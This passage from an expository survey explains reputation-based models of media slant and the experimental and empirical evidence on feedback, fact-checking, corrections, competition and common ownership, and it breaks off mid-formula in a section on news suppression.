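In their simplest case, there are two states and two signals, and the expert looks better if her report turns out to be right, so she reports whichever state she thinks is likelier. Honest reporting is an equilibrium only if the prior probability of the expected state is no greater than the average accuracy of experts like her. With the running example's numbers, a source that did not know its type would expect its signal to be right 79 percent of the time, so it could be honest with readers whose prior is 0.65. If the source and its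 readers both started from a prior of 0.85, the source would still think R was 60 percent likely after an l signal, and it would report r.

Both models produce reports that lean toward the expected answer, but for different reasons. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's game without feedback, a normal source tries to match the reports of a better one, so it may report r even when its evidence makes L more likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert reports r because she thinks it is more likely to prove correct, but she doesn't reveal that her own signal pointed the other way. That information could be valuable to someone combining the views of several experts.

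The problem is worse when the expert can report any number instead of one of two answers. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete honesty is then impossible except in special cases. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2 percent and a forecaster's own data indicate 6 percent. She knows the truth probably lies between the two, and that a forecast far from the outcome would make her data look poor. If her clients took her reports at face value, she would shade them toward 2. Clients who understand this will not take an exact figure at face value, and in one equilibrium she can credibly tell them only whether her data were above or below 2 percent. Her clients are not misled on average, but they learn less than she knows.

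Ottaviani and Sørensen also consider experts who know their own ability. With two states and a prior stronger than the weaker expert's signal, the most informative equilibrium resembles Gentzkow and Shapiro's. Able experts always report the unexpected signal when they receive it, and less able ones do so only some of the time. This lends some support to the assumption that high-quality sources are honest, since the able experts here report honestly even though they are free to lie.

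### A laboratory test

These models are hard to test on real experts because researchers rarely know what an expert privately believed. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) avoids this problem with an experiment in which 94 people played reporters and evaluators. A computer drew a ball from one of two equally likely urns, and nobody knew which. The ball had a shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The core represented the state of the world, and the reporter saw only the shell. In the informative urn, the shell always matched the core, while in the uninformative urn it gave no clue to the core's colour.

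Before each draw, the reporter chose either to report the shell's colour truthfully or to report blue whatever she saw. The evaluator then saw the report and the core, and stated how likely it was that the ball came from the informative urn. The experimenters paid reporters in proportion to this stated likelihood and paid evaluators for its accuracy.

In some rounds, 60 percent of the cores were blue. A core with an orange shell was orange with probability 67 percent, so truthful reporting could be an equilibrium, as could always reporting blue. In other rounds, 80 percent of the cores were blue. A core with an orange shell was still blue with probability 57 percent, and the only equilibrium was to always report blue.

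Once they had some experience, reporters chose the truthful plan 49 percent of the time when six cores in ten were blue and 37 percent of the time when eight were. This drop fits the theory, but the overall levels fit it less well, since reporters misreported about half the time even where honesty paid slightly better. About 41 percent of reporters usually misreported in both conditions, and 30 percent were usually truthful in both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15 percent switched from honesty to misreporting as the theory predicts.

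Evaluators rightly gave higher marks to correct reports than to incorrect ones, but they misjudged how reporters were behaving. When eight cores in ten were blue, more reporters said blue regardless of the shell, so a wrong blue report was weaker evidence of an uninformative urn. Given what reporters actually did, evaluators should have put the chance of an informative urn at 44 percent after such a report, up from 40 percent in the other condition. Instead, their average assessment fell from 35 percent to 30 percent. Meloso and colleagues suggest that evaluators took accuracy as a sign of honesty and inaccuracy as a sign of lying.

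The experiment is a closer test of Ottaviani and Sørensen's model than of Gentzkow and Shapiro's, because reporters did not know their own type and evaluators always saw the true state. It does not show whether a normal source would match the reports of a better one when nobody can check them. Both models also assume that the audience correctly allows for slant. The evaluators in the experiment did not, even after dozens of rounds with immediate feedback, and newspaper readers get much less feedback.

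Further sessions tested whether the evaluators' beliefs were responsible for the misreporting. Meloso and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with a computer program that applied Bayes' rule and treated every report as truthful. The share of truthful plans rose by 17 percentage points, to about two thirds, when six cores in ten were blue, but hardly changed when eight were. Reporters behaved just as they had with people when a second program started with no assumption about their honesty and learned from experience. Their early reports were so mixed that the program never learned to treat them as reliable, so reporters had little to gain from becoming honest.

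## How later checking against the facts reduces slant

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's full model, readers may learn the true state in time to judge the source by it. The probability that they do, the feedback probability μ, is close to 1 for a weather forecast and close to 0 for a story about how a tax cut affected employment.

High-quality sources are never wrong in this model, so a report that turns out to be false proves that the source is normal, and its reputation drops to zero. A report that turns out to be true raises its reputation. A normal source that has received the signal l and is thinking of reporting r must therefore weigh the reward for agreeing with readers against the risk that they will learn the report is false.

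### The gain and the loss

Let A be the reputation the source gains by reporting r instead of l if nobody checks. Let B be the reputation it expects to lose by doing so if readers learn the truth. Its expected gain from misreporting is

(1 − μ)A − μB.

To work out B, let p be the probability that the source itself gives to L after receiving l. Then

B = p × (reputation after a correct l) − (1 − p) × (reputation after a correct r).

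If μ is 1, only B matters, and the source's best choice is to report the state it thinks is more likely. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that the source's prior is moderate enough that the signal determines which state that is, so it reports honestly. If μ is 0, only A matters, and the source slants as it does in the game without feedback.

Their Proposition 1 covers the cases in between. For any μ above zero there is exactly one equilibrium, in which a normal source always reports r truthfully and misreports l with a probability σ below one. Slant falls as μ rises, and it reaches zero at a threshold μ* strictly between 0 and 1. Below the threshold, slant also rises with the strength of readers' prior.

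The proof starts from honest reporting at μ = 1 and lowers μ. As long as reports stay honest, A and B do not change, and only the weights on them move. The two sides balance when (1 − μ*)A = μ*B, which gives

μ* = A/(A + B).

If μ falls further, normal sources gain from misreporting, and some begin to do it. Their slant then reduces A, because readers learn that normal sources often report r. It also increases B, because fewer normal sources report l, so a correct l is better evidence of quality. Slant grows until the gain from misreporting returns to zero. A source that received r never misreports, since it thinks R is more likely and would risk more by reporting l.

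### The example with feedback

Suppose that the source's payoff is simply its reputation, and that its own prior is 0.5, so that after receiving l it gives L a probability of 0.7. Readers still have a prior of 0.65. If they expect honest reports,

A = 0.195/0.587 − 0.105/0.413 = 0.332 − 0.254 = 0.078.

An honest normal source is right 70 percent of the time in either state, so any correct report raises reputation to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.380. Therefore

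B = 0.7 × 0.380 − 0.3 × 0.380 = 0.152,

and μ* = 0.078/(0.078 + 0.152) ≈ 0.34. The source reports honestly if readers learn the truth at least about a third of the time.

For lower values of μ, A and B depend on σ:

A = 0.195/[0.195 + 0.7(0.56 + 0.44σ)] − 0.105/[0.105 + 0.7 × 0.44(1 − σ)]

B = 0.7 × 0.3/[0.3 + 0.49(1 − σ)] − 0.3 × 0.3/[0.3 + 0.7(0.7 + 0.3σ)]

The equilibrium is the σ at which (1 − μ)A = μB. At μ = 0.2, σ is about 0.095, A is 0.043 and B is 0.171, so both sides of the equation are about 0.034.

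| Feedback μ | Slant σ | How often a normal source is right when L is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 0.095 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 68% |
| 0.34 or more | 0 | 70% |

The source's payoff is the sum of its reputations with individual readers, so its expected payoff is the same whether all readers learn the truth a third of the time or a third of them always learn it. A minority of attentive readers can therefore be enough to make the source report honestly to everyone.

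The threshold depends on both the readers' prior and the source's own beliefs. It is 0.25 if readers' prior is 0.6 and rises to 0.41 as their prior approaches 0.7. Feedback reduces slant least when the source shares its readers' prior. If that prior is 0.65, the source still gives R a probability of 0.44 after receiving l, so it risks less by misreporting, and the threshold rises to 0.64.

Allowing high-quality sources to make mistakes changes the threshold much less. If they were right 95 percent of the time instead of always, the threshold would move only from 0.34 to 0.35. One error would no longer ruin a source's reputation, but agreement would also be weaker evidence of quality.

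### Weather, football and earnings

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict little slant in forecasts of weather, sport or share prices, where the outcome is soon known. They expect more in coverage of a foreign war, tax policy or the evidence on global warming. They cite three kinds of forecast as support for the first half of this prediction. Weather forecasts are fairly well calibrated, meaning it rains on about 30 percent of the occasions when forecasters put the chance at 30 percent. The New York Times sports editor's picks of football winners from 1994 to 2000 did not unduly favour the local teams. The third kind is analysts' forecasts of company earnings, which the company's results confirm or refute within months.

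This evidence is suggestive at best. It shows little slant where feedback is quick, but none of the three cases compares the same source on similar questions with and without feedback. The football picks come from one editor and are an awkward test, because the model predicts slant toward what readers expect, and a loyal fan may well expect the team to lose.

Even the weather evidence has exceptions. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 forecasts for 42 American locations with what happened. Same-day forecasts of a 40 to 90 percent chance of rain roughly matched how often it rained. But when the channel gave a 20 percent same-day chance, it rained only 5.5 percent of the time.

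This does not look like slant toward viewers' priors. Rain fell in only about a fifth of the forecast periods, so a forecaster who wanted to match expectations would have erred toward dry weather. Bickel and Kim suggest that the forecasters' tools may have contributed. When forecasters changed a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy", software adjusted the probability to fit. *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, by Bickel, Floehr and Kim, also attributes the channel's performance to its forecasting policies and tools.

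Still, the error survived even though viewers see the weather every day, because one dry day does not refute a 20 percent forecast. A viewer who wrote down fifty of these forecasts would expect ten wet days and see about three, but few viewers keep such records. For forecasts given as probabilities, μ can therefore be low even when everyone knows whether it rained.

### Feedback or stakes

The same pattern might have a different cause. A person who trusts a bad forecast gets wet, and an investor who trusts a bad earnings estimate loses money. A person with mistaken views about a foreign war usually suffers no harm from them, since one vote hardly ever decides an election. Perhaps readers demand accuracy where mistakes would hurt them and prefer news that confirms their beliefs elsewhere, in which case feedback explains little of the pattern.

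Meloso and colleagues quote the economists Keane and Runkle, who argued in 1998 that analysts' forecasts must reflect what they really expect because their livelihoods depend on accuracy.

In the reputation model, making a good reputation more valuable does not by itself reduce slant. If its value doubles, A and B both double and the threshold stays the same. The threshold does depend on how the payoff rises with reputation. If the payoff rises with the square root of reputation, so that losing all of one's reputation is disproportionately harmful, the threshold in the example falls to 0.23. If it rises with the square, so that most of the reward goes to the best-regarded sources, the threshold rises to 0.44.

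The two explanations, feedback and stakes, make different predictions when only one of these factors is present. Football picks have quick feedback, and most readers who do not bet have nothing at stake, so the lack of slant there favours the feedback explanation. With advice on a long illness, the patient has a lot to lose but may never find out whether a different treatment would have worked better. The reputation model predicts slanted advice in that case, while the stakes explanation predicts honest advice. None of Gentzkow and Shapiro's three examples is like this. In practice the two causes probably work together, because people with money at risk check more often.

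In a laboratory experiment by Meloso and colleagues, guaranteed feedback and a cash reward were not enough to produce honesty. Salvatore Nunnari, one of the researchers, concludes in Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable* that evaluators should judge an expert by how accurate the advice proved, rather than by the advice itself.

### Late and selective feedback

The truth often comes out after readers have renewed their subscriptions several times. If it always comes out, but only after the source has collected three quarters of the profit that depends on the story, the source weighs A by 0.75 and B by 0.25. These are the same weights as when μ is 0.25, so in the example the source would still slant.

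A journal may withdraw a study long after the press has covered it. In Retraction Watch's *Why don’t journalists circle back to cover retractions?* (2026), the researcher Malgorzata Iwaniec-Thompson recommends treating a retraction as a continuation of the original story, though she acknowledges that journalists would have to write new stories. The journalists she interviewed favoured phrases such as "early results suggest", which can preserve readers' trust if the finding is later overturned. These phrases are often accurate, but they also give later evidence less to refute.

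Selective checking can do very little to reduce slant. Suppose readers check every report of l, because it surprises them, and never check reports of r. A source that honestly reports l estimates that it has a 0.7 probability of being proved right, which would give it a reputation of 0.38. If it is proved wrong, its reputation falls to zero. Its expected reputation is therefore 0.27, barely more than the 0.25 it would have if nobody checked, and still below the 0.33 it can get by reporting r. Slant falls only from 0.20 to 0.19.

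If readers check only the reports of r, the source becomes honest once they check about 36 percent of them, almost the same threshold as when they check both kinds. Nearly all the deterrent therefore comes from checking the reports that readers are already inclined to believe, which are probably the ones they check least. In the capital punishment experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, people found studies that supported their views more convincing and better conducted.

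### When readers doubt the check

So far, readers have learned the truth, but more often they get a second opinion, such as a fact-check, and have to decide how far to believe it. Suppose a fact-checker reviews every story and readers know that it is right 80 percent of the time. If it contradicts an r report from a source they expect to be honest, they lower the source's reputation from 0.33 to 0.24. If it contradicts an l report, they lower it from 0.25 to 0.13. The reputation falls further after the l report, which readers did not expect, because they already suspected that it was wrong.

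A source that has received l would then expect a reputation of 0.29 from reporting r and 0.26 from reporting l, so it would slant even though somebody checks every story. In this example, the source reports honestly only if the fact-checker is right more than about 86 percent of the time. The same arithmetic would apply to a fallible automatic grader of an AI assistant's answers.

Experiments confirm that people judge corrections partly by who makes them. Ecker and Antonio (2021) found that retractions from sources people considered untrustworthy had no effect, and that the source's expertise made no difference. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports a preregistered experiment in which both expertise and integrity mattered. The results differ on expertise, but in both cases a correction's effect depends on trust in its source, which readers may not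 have.

Citing science does not always make people trust a correction. In *When scientific sources fail to convince*, Lande-Brenner, Ecker and Mayo (2026) simulated a WhatsApp conversation containing disinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. A correction that cited science backfired in the uncertain conditions of early 2021 and had no effect on vaccine sceptics in 2024. Encouraging people to think about evidence made such corrections more effective.

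*Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two Chilean experiments with 1,472 participants in which political fact-checks reduced misperceptions but also made people trust the news less and see the media as more biased. The effect was stronger when the fact-check debunked a claim that suited the reader's politics.

PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* describes research with a similar result, in which people distrusted journalists who debunked a claim more than those who confirmed one. The researchers used only claims that participants had found plausible. The reputation argument predicts that journalists lose trust when they debunk such claims, because readers expect the claims to be confirmed. In The Fulcrum, the researchers write that trust depended on the journalist's conclusion, and that explaining how the journalist reached it did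 not help as one might expect. They also suspect that debunking simply seems negative. Testing claims that participants thought false would help to separate the two explanations, because the reputation argument predicts that journalists gain trust by debunking those.

### What a correction costs the outlet

The outlet that published a story is often the first to know that it is wrong. Whether readers learn of the error then depends on what the outlet expects to lose by admitting it.

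Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, measured that loss with 2,862 American respondents and a simulated Twitter feed. Everyone saw a post from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation about a Canadian who had supposedly become an executioner for the Islamic State group. They then saw a retraction from the broadcaster, a third party's post questioning the story, both, or neither. The effects below are differences from the group that saw neither, in points on four-point scales.

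| What respondents saw | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Third-party criticism | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, criticism first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Only 19 percent of people who saw the retraction alone still thought the claim at least somewhat accurate, compared with 63 percent of those who saw neither message. The retraction reduced trust only slightly, whereas in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model an error destroys it entirely. Even this small loss gave the outlet a reason to stay silent. A retraction lowered trust further even after a critic had questioned the story, and retracting before the critic spoke gave no measurable protection. Trust fell most among people who had the most confidence in the media to begin with.

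Freitag and colleagues tested one obscure story from an outlet that few Americans know well, and they did not follow respondents over time. Their third party only raised doubts, while the broadcaster admitted that its reporting had fallen short, so the experiment does not show that a source loses more trust by admitting an error than by having someone else expose it. In a preregistered study, *Continued memory for misinformation, continued trust in the sources that spread it*, participants heard news reports, some of which the source later corrected. Corrections made them rely less on the original claim but did not change their trust in the source, although negative wording reduced it.

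More recent work suggests that the way an outlet presents a correction affects readers' trust. In *Explain Yourself*, de Vos, Iordanou and Chinn (2026) gave 178 people science and technology articles with or without a correction, and with or without an explanation of why corrections are valuable. Corrections made the author seem less expert. The explanation raised trust in the article and its author, and partly offset the loss of trust in journalism that corrections caused.

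It may also matter who corrects an error first. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people talk with a chatbot that made a false statement about health. The correction later came from the chatbot itself, a web page or a second, "expert" chatbot. All three corrections changed beliefs about equally. On a seven-point scale, people rated the first chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 when it corrected itself, 4.76 when the web page corrected it and 4.79 when the expert chatbot did.

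Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage the chatbot's credibility, but they could not measure this because they had no group in which the error went uncorrected. Their experiment shows that a source does better to admit an error than to have someone else reveal it. Freitag and colleagues found that saying nothing about an error worked better than admitting it. A source therefore has a reason to correct itself only if it expects someone else to expose the error. CBS News apologised in 2004 for a report on George W. Bush's military service only after evidence emerged that the documents behind it might be forgeries.

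Readers may not remember a correction for long. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, report that people revise their beliefs very well at first but then drift back toward their earlier beliefs. Readers who forget the correction may also forget that the source was wrong, in which case the source escapes part of the penalty meant to keep it honest.

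## Competition, common ownership and divided audiences

Readers can also catch a false report by comparing it with what other outlets print. An outlet that suppresses an unexpected story takes a bigger risk if a competitor may run it. Gentzkow and Shapiro add competitors to their 2006 model in Propositions 3 and 4, where the effect on slant depends on who owns the outlets.

### Independent rivals

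In Proposition 3, each rival has its own owner, information and reputation to protect. With more rivals, readers are more likely to discover a false report, so competition reduces slant, as a rise in the feedback probability μ would.

The running example shows roughly how many rivals are needed. Suppose several sources cover the same question, each with its own independent signal and a 0.3 probability of being high-quality. Readers have a prior of 0.65, see every report and have no other way to learn the truth. A normal source with a prior of 0.5 has received l. If readers expect every source to be honest, this source's expected reputation is as follows.

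| Independent rivals | If it reports r | If it reports l |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Readers learn the truth | 0.11 | 0.27 |

One rival cuts a source's gain from misreporting by more than half, and with two rivals the source does better by reporting honestly. A source that reports r when it has two rivals expects both to contradict it 45 percent of the time, and when they do, its reputation falls to 0.13. A source that shares its readers' prior of 0.65 is less sure that l is true, so it expects less contradiction, and it takes five rivals to make honesty its better choice.

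If the rivals all rely on the same news agency, they will make the same mistakes, and readers will learn little from their agreement. The rivals must also be fairly honest. A rival that suppresses its own l signals will seldom contradict another outlet's false report of r, so slant at one outlet makes slant safer for the others.

Many readers never compare one outlet's reports with another's. *Media market structure and confirmatory news* (Panova, 2026) cites a study of Italian daily newspapers in which the share of a paper's readers who read no other daily averaged between 25 and 62 percent, depending on the paper. In Panova's own model, all readers share the same prior and can use either of two outlets, both or neither. The outlets do not know how competent they are. If they print the same story, they look equally competent, and readers usually go on using both. If they disagree, readers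 keep only the outlet that proved right or, if the truth stays hidden, the one that printed what they expected.

A second outlet can make honest reporting riskier or safer, depending on the strength of readers' priors. When priors are weak, a monopolist can report honestly because it keeps its readers even after an unexpected report, but if it has a competitor, those readers can switch. When priors are strong, a monopolist loses its readers after an unexpected report that nobody can check, but two outlets may each keep their readers if both publish the same unexpected report.

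Suppose that the less competent outlets are right 75 percent of the time. If readers are 80 percent sure of the expected answer, Panova's formulas imply that a monopolist can be honest even if readers never learn the truth, while two competitors can be honest only if readers learn it at least 45 percent of the time. If readers are 85 percent sure, they must learn the truth at least 90 percent of the time for the monopolist to be honest and 71 percent for the competitors.

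Other theorists are also cautious about competition. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) model a market where misrepresenting facts is costly. They find that competition restrains the established outlet but adds a few distortions, and that it may improve readers' decisions without benefiting society as a whole. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang show that competition can increase bias when readers have to learn whom to trust.

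### Outlets with one owner

In Proposition 4, one owner controls all the outlets and has no reason to let one of them expose another. If the owner decides to suppress an unexpected story, every outlet suppresses it, and each appears to confirm the rest. Readers who know about the common ownership treat the extra reports as copies of the first. Without feedback, slant in the example stays at 0.20 whether the owner has one outlet or ten.

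American regulators have limited media ownership for a different reason. According to Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2010 study of newspapers, the Federal Communications Commission traditionally assumed that an outlet's views follow its owner's, and tried to spread ownership to diversify opinion. In Proposition 4, owners have no political views, and common ownership does harm because it removes a check on errors. Separate owners would provide that check even if they all held the same opinions.

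Co-owned outlets cover more similar events than other outlets do. Matter and Widmer (2026), in *Who Owns the Online Media?*, traced the owners of 4,578 news sites in ten countries and compared the events the sites covered. On a scale from zero to one, similarity averaged 0.42 for pairs of sites with the same immediate owner and 0.04 for other pairs. Among pairs that came under common ownership or left it between 2020 and 2023, similarity was 0.33 higher when they shared an owner. Pairs that came under common ownership had not been growing more similar beforehand.

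Matter and Widmer see two reasons why news sites with the same owner resemble each other. The sites share articles, which would explain why they cover the same events in politics and elsewhere. Owners may also impose a political line, which would explain why the link between common ownership and similar tone is about twice as strong for political events. In either case, a reader who consults a second site with the same owner gets less independent evidence than she may think. But the study does not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether co-owned sites leave each other's errors uncorrected. Owners also did not acquire sites at random, so some of the similarity may not result from common ownership.

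### Readers who disagree

So far all readers have had the same prior. In Proposition 5, half of them have a prior of 0.65 and the other half a prior of 0.35, and there are two sources. The model then has three equilibria. In one, each source draws equally from both groups and reports honestly. In the other two, which are segmented, each group uses its own source, and that source slants toward the group's prior. The segmented equilibria differ only in which source serves which group.

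A source with an evenly mixed audience gains nothing from slant. If readers expect honesty, a report of r earns the source 0.078 more reputation than a report of l among readers who lean toward R, and 0.078 less among those who lean toward L. These effects cancel, so even a slight chance of feedback makes honesty strictly better than slanting. If readers expected the source to slant toward R, a report of l would earn it more reputation overall than a report of r, and the source would stop slanting.

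In a segmented equilibrium without feedback, each normal source has the same slant as before, about 0.20, so the one that leans toward R is still right with probability 0.76 in state R and 0.56 in state L. Its own readers, who think R has a probability of 0.65, put its accuracy at

0.65 × 0.76 + 0.35 × 0.56 ≈ 0.69,

while readers in the other group put it at

0.35 × 0.76 + 0.65 × 0.56 ≈ 0.63.

The two groups agree about how a source behaves in each state and disagree only about which state is more likely. Each thinks the other group's source is about six percentage points less accurate than its own, so nobody wants to switch. Both groups would prefer an honest normal source, which would be right 70 percent of the time, but neither source can credibly promise honesty.

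The honest equilibrium is fragile if readers never learn the truth. If three quarters of a source's audience lean toward R, its slant rises to about 0.10. It then looks 69.5 percent accurate to those readers and 66.5 percent accurate to the rest, who will prefer a source that leans the other way. As they leave, the audience becomes more one-sided and the slant increases. If readers instead learn the truth one time in ten, the source stays honest until one group makes up about 61 percent of its audience. A source with a single reader, such as a personalised AI assistant, never has this protection.

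*Competitive capture of public opinion* models slant that comes from rival interests trying to influence the news. Readers in this model also knowingly choose like-minded sources. The interests' opposing efforts do not cancel out, because citizens know that some messages come from these interests and so discount informative messages too. As a result, society learns less.

### Competition when readers enjoy agreement

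Mullainathan and Shleifer reach a less hopeful conclusion about competition because their readers have a taste for confirmation. A newspaper receives data d about some quantity, such as the state of the economy, adds slant s and prints n = d + s. A reader who expects the quantity to be b and pays a price P gets utility

ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P,

where ū is the basic value of reading the news. The term with χ is her dislike of slant, and the term with φ is her dislike of news that conflicts with her beliefs. The slant she likes best balances the two:

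s = φ(b − d)/(χ + φ).

If χ and φ are equal, the report falls halfway between the reader's belief and the data. Suppose both equal 1, every reader expects 1, and the data are 0.4. A monopolist prints 0.7, and so do two competitors, because each would lose its readers by printing anything they liked less. Competition lowers the price to zero but does not change the slant.

Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and all readers value the news enough to buy it. A monopolist aims at the middle, 0, and prints 0.2, halfway between 0 and the data. Two competitors aim at −1.5 and 1.5, beyond their most extreme readers, and print −0.55 and 0.95.

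Competing papers move so far apart because they choose their slant before they set their prices. When two papers are far apart, a small discount wins over few readers, so both can charge more. Each paper loses some readers in the middle by moving outward, but the higher price makes up for this until the papers are 3 apart, although the most extreme readers are only 2 apart. A monopolist with two papers would not need to soften price competition, so it would keep both within the range of its readers' beliefs.

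A reader who buys both papers may still get accurate news. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that papers slant by leaving out facts. If one omits unfavourable facts and the other omits favourable ones, she can recover everything by comparing them. She gains nothing when both papers slant toward the same audience, because they leave out the same facts. Disagreement among readers therefore makes news more slanted for the average reader but more accurate for one who compares both papers. However, few people make this comparison, and opposing papers may not cover the same facts closely enough for it to work.

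Mullainathan and Shleifer apply the argument to proposals for bringing more Western news to the Arab world, which Gentzkow and Shapiro appeared to endorse in 2004 as a way of moderating opinion. They warn that the new channels would mostly attract people who already sympathised with the West, and that Al Jazeera might respond by becoming more extreme.

### Which assumptions matter

The models differ partly in what readers want. If φ is zero, Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspapers do not slant, with or without competition.

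The two models also differ in what readers can learn from a competitor. Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspapers announce their slant in advance and keep to it. Both papers see the same data, and nobody doubts the quality of their information. A reader who notices that they disagree therefore has no reason to think less of either. In the reputation model, sources cannot commit to honesty, readers are unsure of their quality, and each source has its own signal. When two sources contradict each other, readers have evidence that at least one of them is not high-quality.

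Price competition explains why papers slant beyond their most extreme readers. Nothing in the reputation model pushes a source that far.

| Change in the market | Reputation model | Taste for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| An independent outlet enters; readers agree | Less slant | Same slant, lower prices |
| An independent outlet enters; readers are divided | Honest reporting, or one slanted source for each group | More slant, with outlets on opposite sides |
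| Two competing outlets merge | More slant if readers had been comparing them | Same slant if readers agree; less extreme slant if they are divided |
| Readers learn the truth sooner | Less slant | No change |

The two theories disagree most clearly about what happens when an outlet enters a market whose readers already agree.

### Television stations and newspapers

Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2006 paper uses local television coverage of the 2000 American election in 58 markets to test how competition affects slant. An additional station in a market was associated with a decrease of about 0.006 in their measure of slant. This decrease is consistent with Proposition 3, whereas Mullainathan and Shleifer's model predicts no effect or an increase.

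The evidence is weak, though, because other theories predict the same pattern. Gentzkow and colleagues show that competition also reduces slant when owners have an agenda, even if they all share it, because readers who want accuracy choose the least slanted outlet. The markets with the most stations also tend to be large cities, which may have more varied audiences. Proposition 5 implies that a station with an evenly mixed audience would be honest even without rivals.

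In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro picked the 1,000 phrases that best distinguished Republicans from Democrats in the 2005 Congressional Record, then counted them in 433 daily newspapers. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", compared with 1.3 times as often in the more conservative Washington Times.

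Newspapers with more Republican language sold relatively better in zip codes where more political donors gave to Republicans, even within the same local market. The average newspaper's slant was close to the most profitable level. Moving one standard deviation away from that level would lower a typical paper's variable profit by about 18 percent, though this estimate is imprecise.

Readers' politics explained about 22 percent of the variation in slant within states, and owners explained about 4 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both shares look small partly because the measure is noisy. By Gentzkow and Shapiro's benchmark, about 63 percent of the variation in measured slant is probably error, so readers may explain much more of the real variation. To check that newspapers were not simply shaping their readers' politics, Gentzkow and Shapiro used church attendance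 in earlier decades to predict how each market voted, and the link between readers' politics and slant remained.

Gentzkow and Shapiro cite both Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory and the reputation theory in support of their model of demand, and their results fit either theory. The study provides little evidence about competition, because only a handful of the newspapers had a rival in the same city. The small role of owners is compatible with Proposition 4, which is about outlets that the same readers could compare. If a chain owns one newspaper in Florida and another in New York, their readers would never have compared the two.

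### Later studies

In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) find that journalists have a limited influence on newspapers' slant. They studied more than nine million articles published by almost 300 American newspapers between 2013 and 2018. They trained a language model to predict which party's politicians would share an article on Twitter, then followed journalists who changed jobs. On average, a journalist's slant moved 77 percent of the way from the old newspaper's average to the new one's.

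Journalists have some influence, since the gap did not close completely, but they explain only about 10 percent of the variation in slant. Boxell and colleagues estimate that a workforce split evenly among Democrats, Republicans and non-partisans would move average slant to the right by only 0.04 standard deviations. This is evidence against journalists' agendas as the main cause of slant, but it does not help decide between reputation and a taste for confirmation, since under both theories a newspaper would expect its staff to write for its readers.

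The evidence on owners is more mixed. Gentzkow and Shapiro looked at three changes of ownership and found no clear sign that the newspapers moved toward the slant of the new owner's other papers. Matter and Widmer do find a link between ownership and content, among American sites too. They suggest that reusing articles costs much less online than it did in print. They also measure how similar two outlets' coverage is, whereas Gentzkow and Shapiro measure how far each outlet leans left or right.

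*Media Slant is Contagious* (Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest causal evidence on how one outlet affects others. It studies 718 local newspapers and the spread of Fox News, a conservative cable channel. More people watch Fox where the cable company has given it a favourable channel number, and these numbers were unrelated to newspapers' slant before Fox arrived, so the researchers could separate the channel's effect from existing local opinion. A one-standard-deviation increase in viewership moved local newspapers to the right by half a standard deviation, or about a tenth of the difference between Republican and Democratic speeches in Congress.

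Mullainathan and Shleifer's model suggests that a new outlet on one side may push a moderate incumbent toward the other, but the newspapers in Widmer and colleagues' study moved toward Fox. The researchers found no effect of Fox on the newspapers' circulation and no sign that competitive pressure caused the shift. Copying does not seem to explain the shift either, because coverage of local schools and hospitals, which Fox does not report on, moved as the rest did.

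They think Fox most likely changed readers' politics and the newspapers followed. The shift did not appear until several years after Fox arrived, and it was larger in counties where Fox had moved more votes. Both theories predict that newspapers would respond this way. In the reputation model, a rise in readers' prior on R increases slant toward R, and Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspapers follow any change in b. A new outlet can thus increase slant at its rivals by changing what their readers believe. Neither model includes this effect, because both take readers' initial beliefs as given.

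## Sources that withhold news, admit ignorance or are suspected of an agenda

The sources described so far had to report either r or l, and readers doubted only their competence. But a newspaper can also leave a story out, an expert can say that nobody knows, and readers may suspect either of having an agenda. Each of these possibilities distorts the news differently, and usually does so even when readers have no opinion on the question.

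### Withholding a scandal

In *Reputation and news suppression in the media industry*, Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2018) study a newspaper that may have evidence of a corruption scandal. Readers think there is a 50% chance of a scandal. As in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the newspaper is either high-quality or normal and cares about its reputation. It either reports a scandal or fills the space with ordinary news about politics or sport.

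The chance of feedback now depends on what the newspaper prints. If it reports a scandal, the accusation may lead to an investigation or a trial, so readers learn the truth with probability μ. If it prints ordinary news, nobody investigates and readers never learn the truth.

Suppose that a newspaper's initial reputation, λ, is 0.3, that a normal newspaper's evidence of a scandal is right with probability π = 0.7, and that readers expect the newspaper to publish whatever it finds. Its reputation stays at 0.30 if it publishes ordinary news or a scandal that nobody checks. It rises to 0.38 if the scandal is confirmed and falls to zero if it is refuted. If someone checks, a normal newspaper that publishes a scandal can therefore expect an average reputation of 0.27, so it does better to withhold the story whenever there is any chance of a check.

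In equilibrium, normal newspapers suppress just enough scandals to make publishing as attractive as silence, because the scandals that do appear become better evidence of quality. They never invent a scandal. As μ approaches 1, the share they suppress approaches

λ(1 − π) / [2π(1 − λ)],

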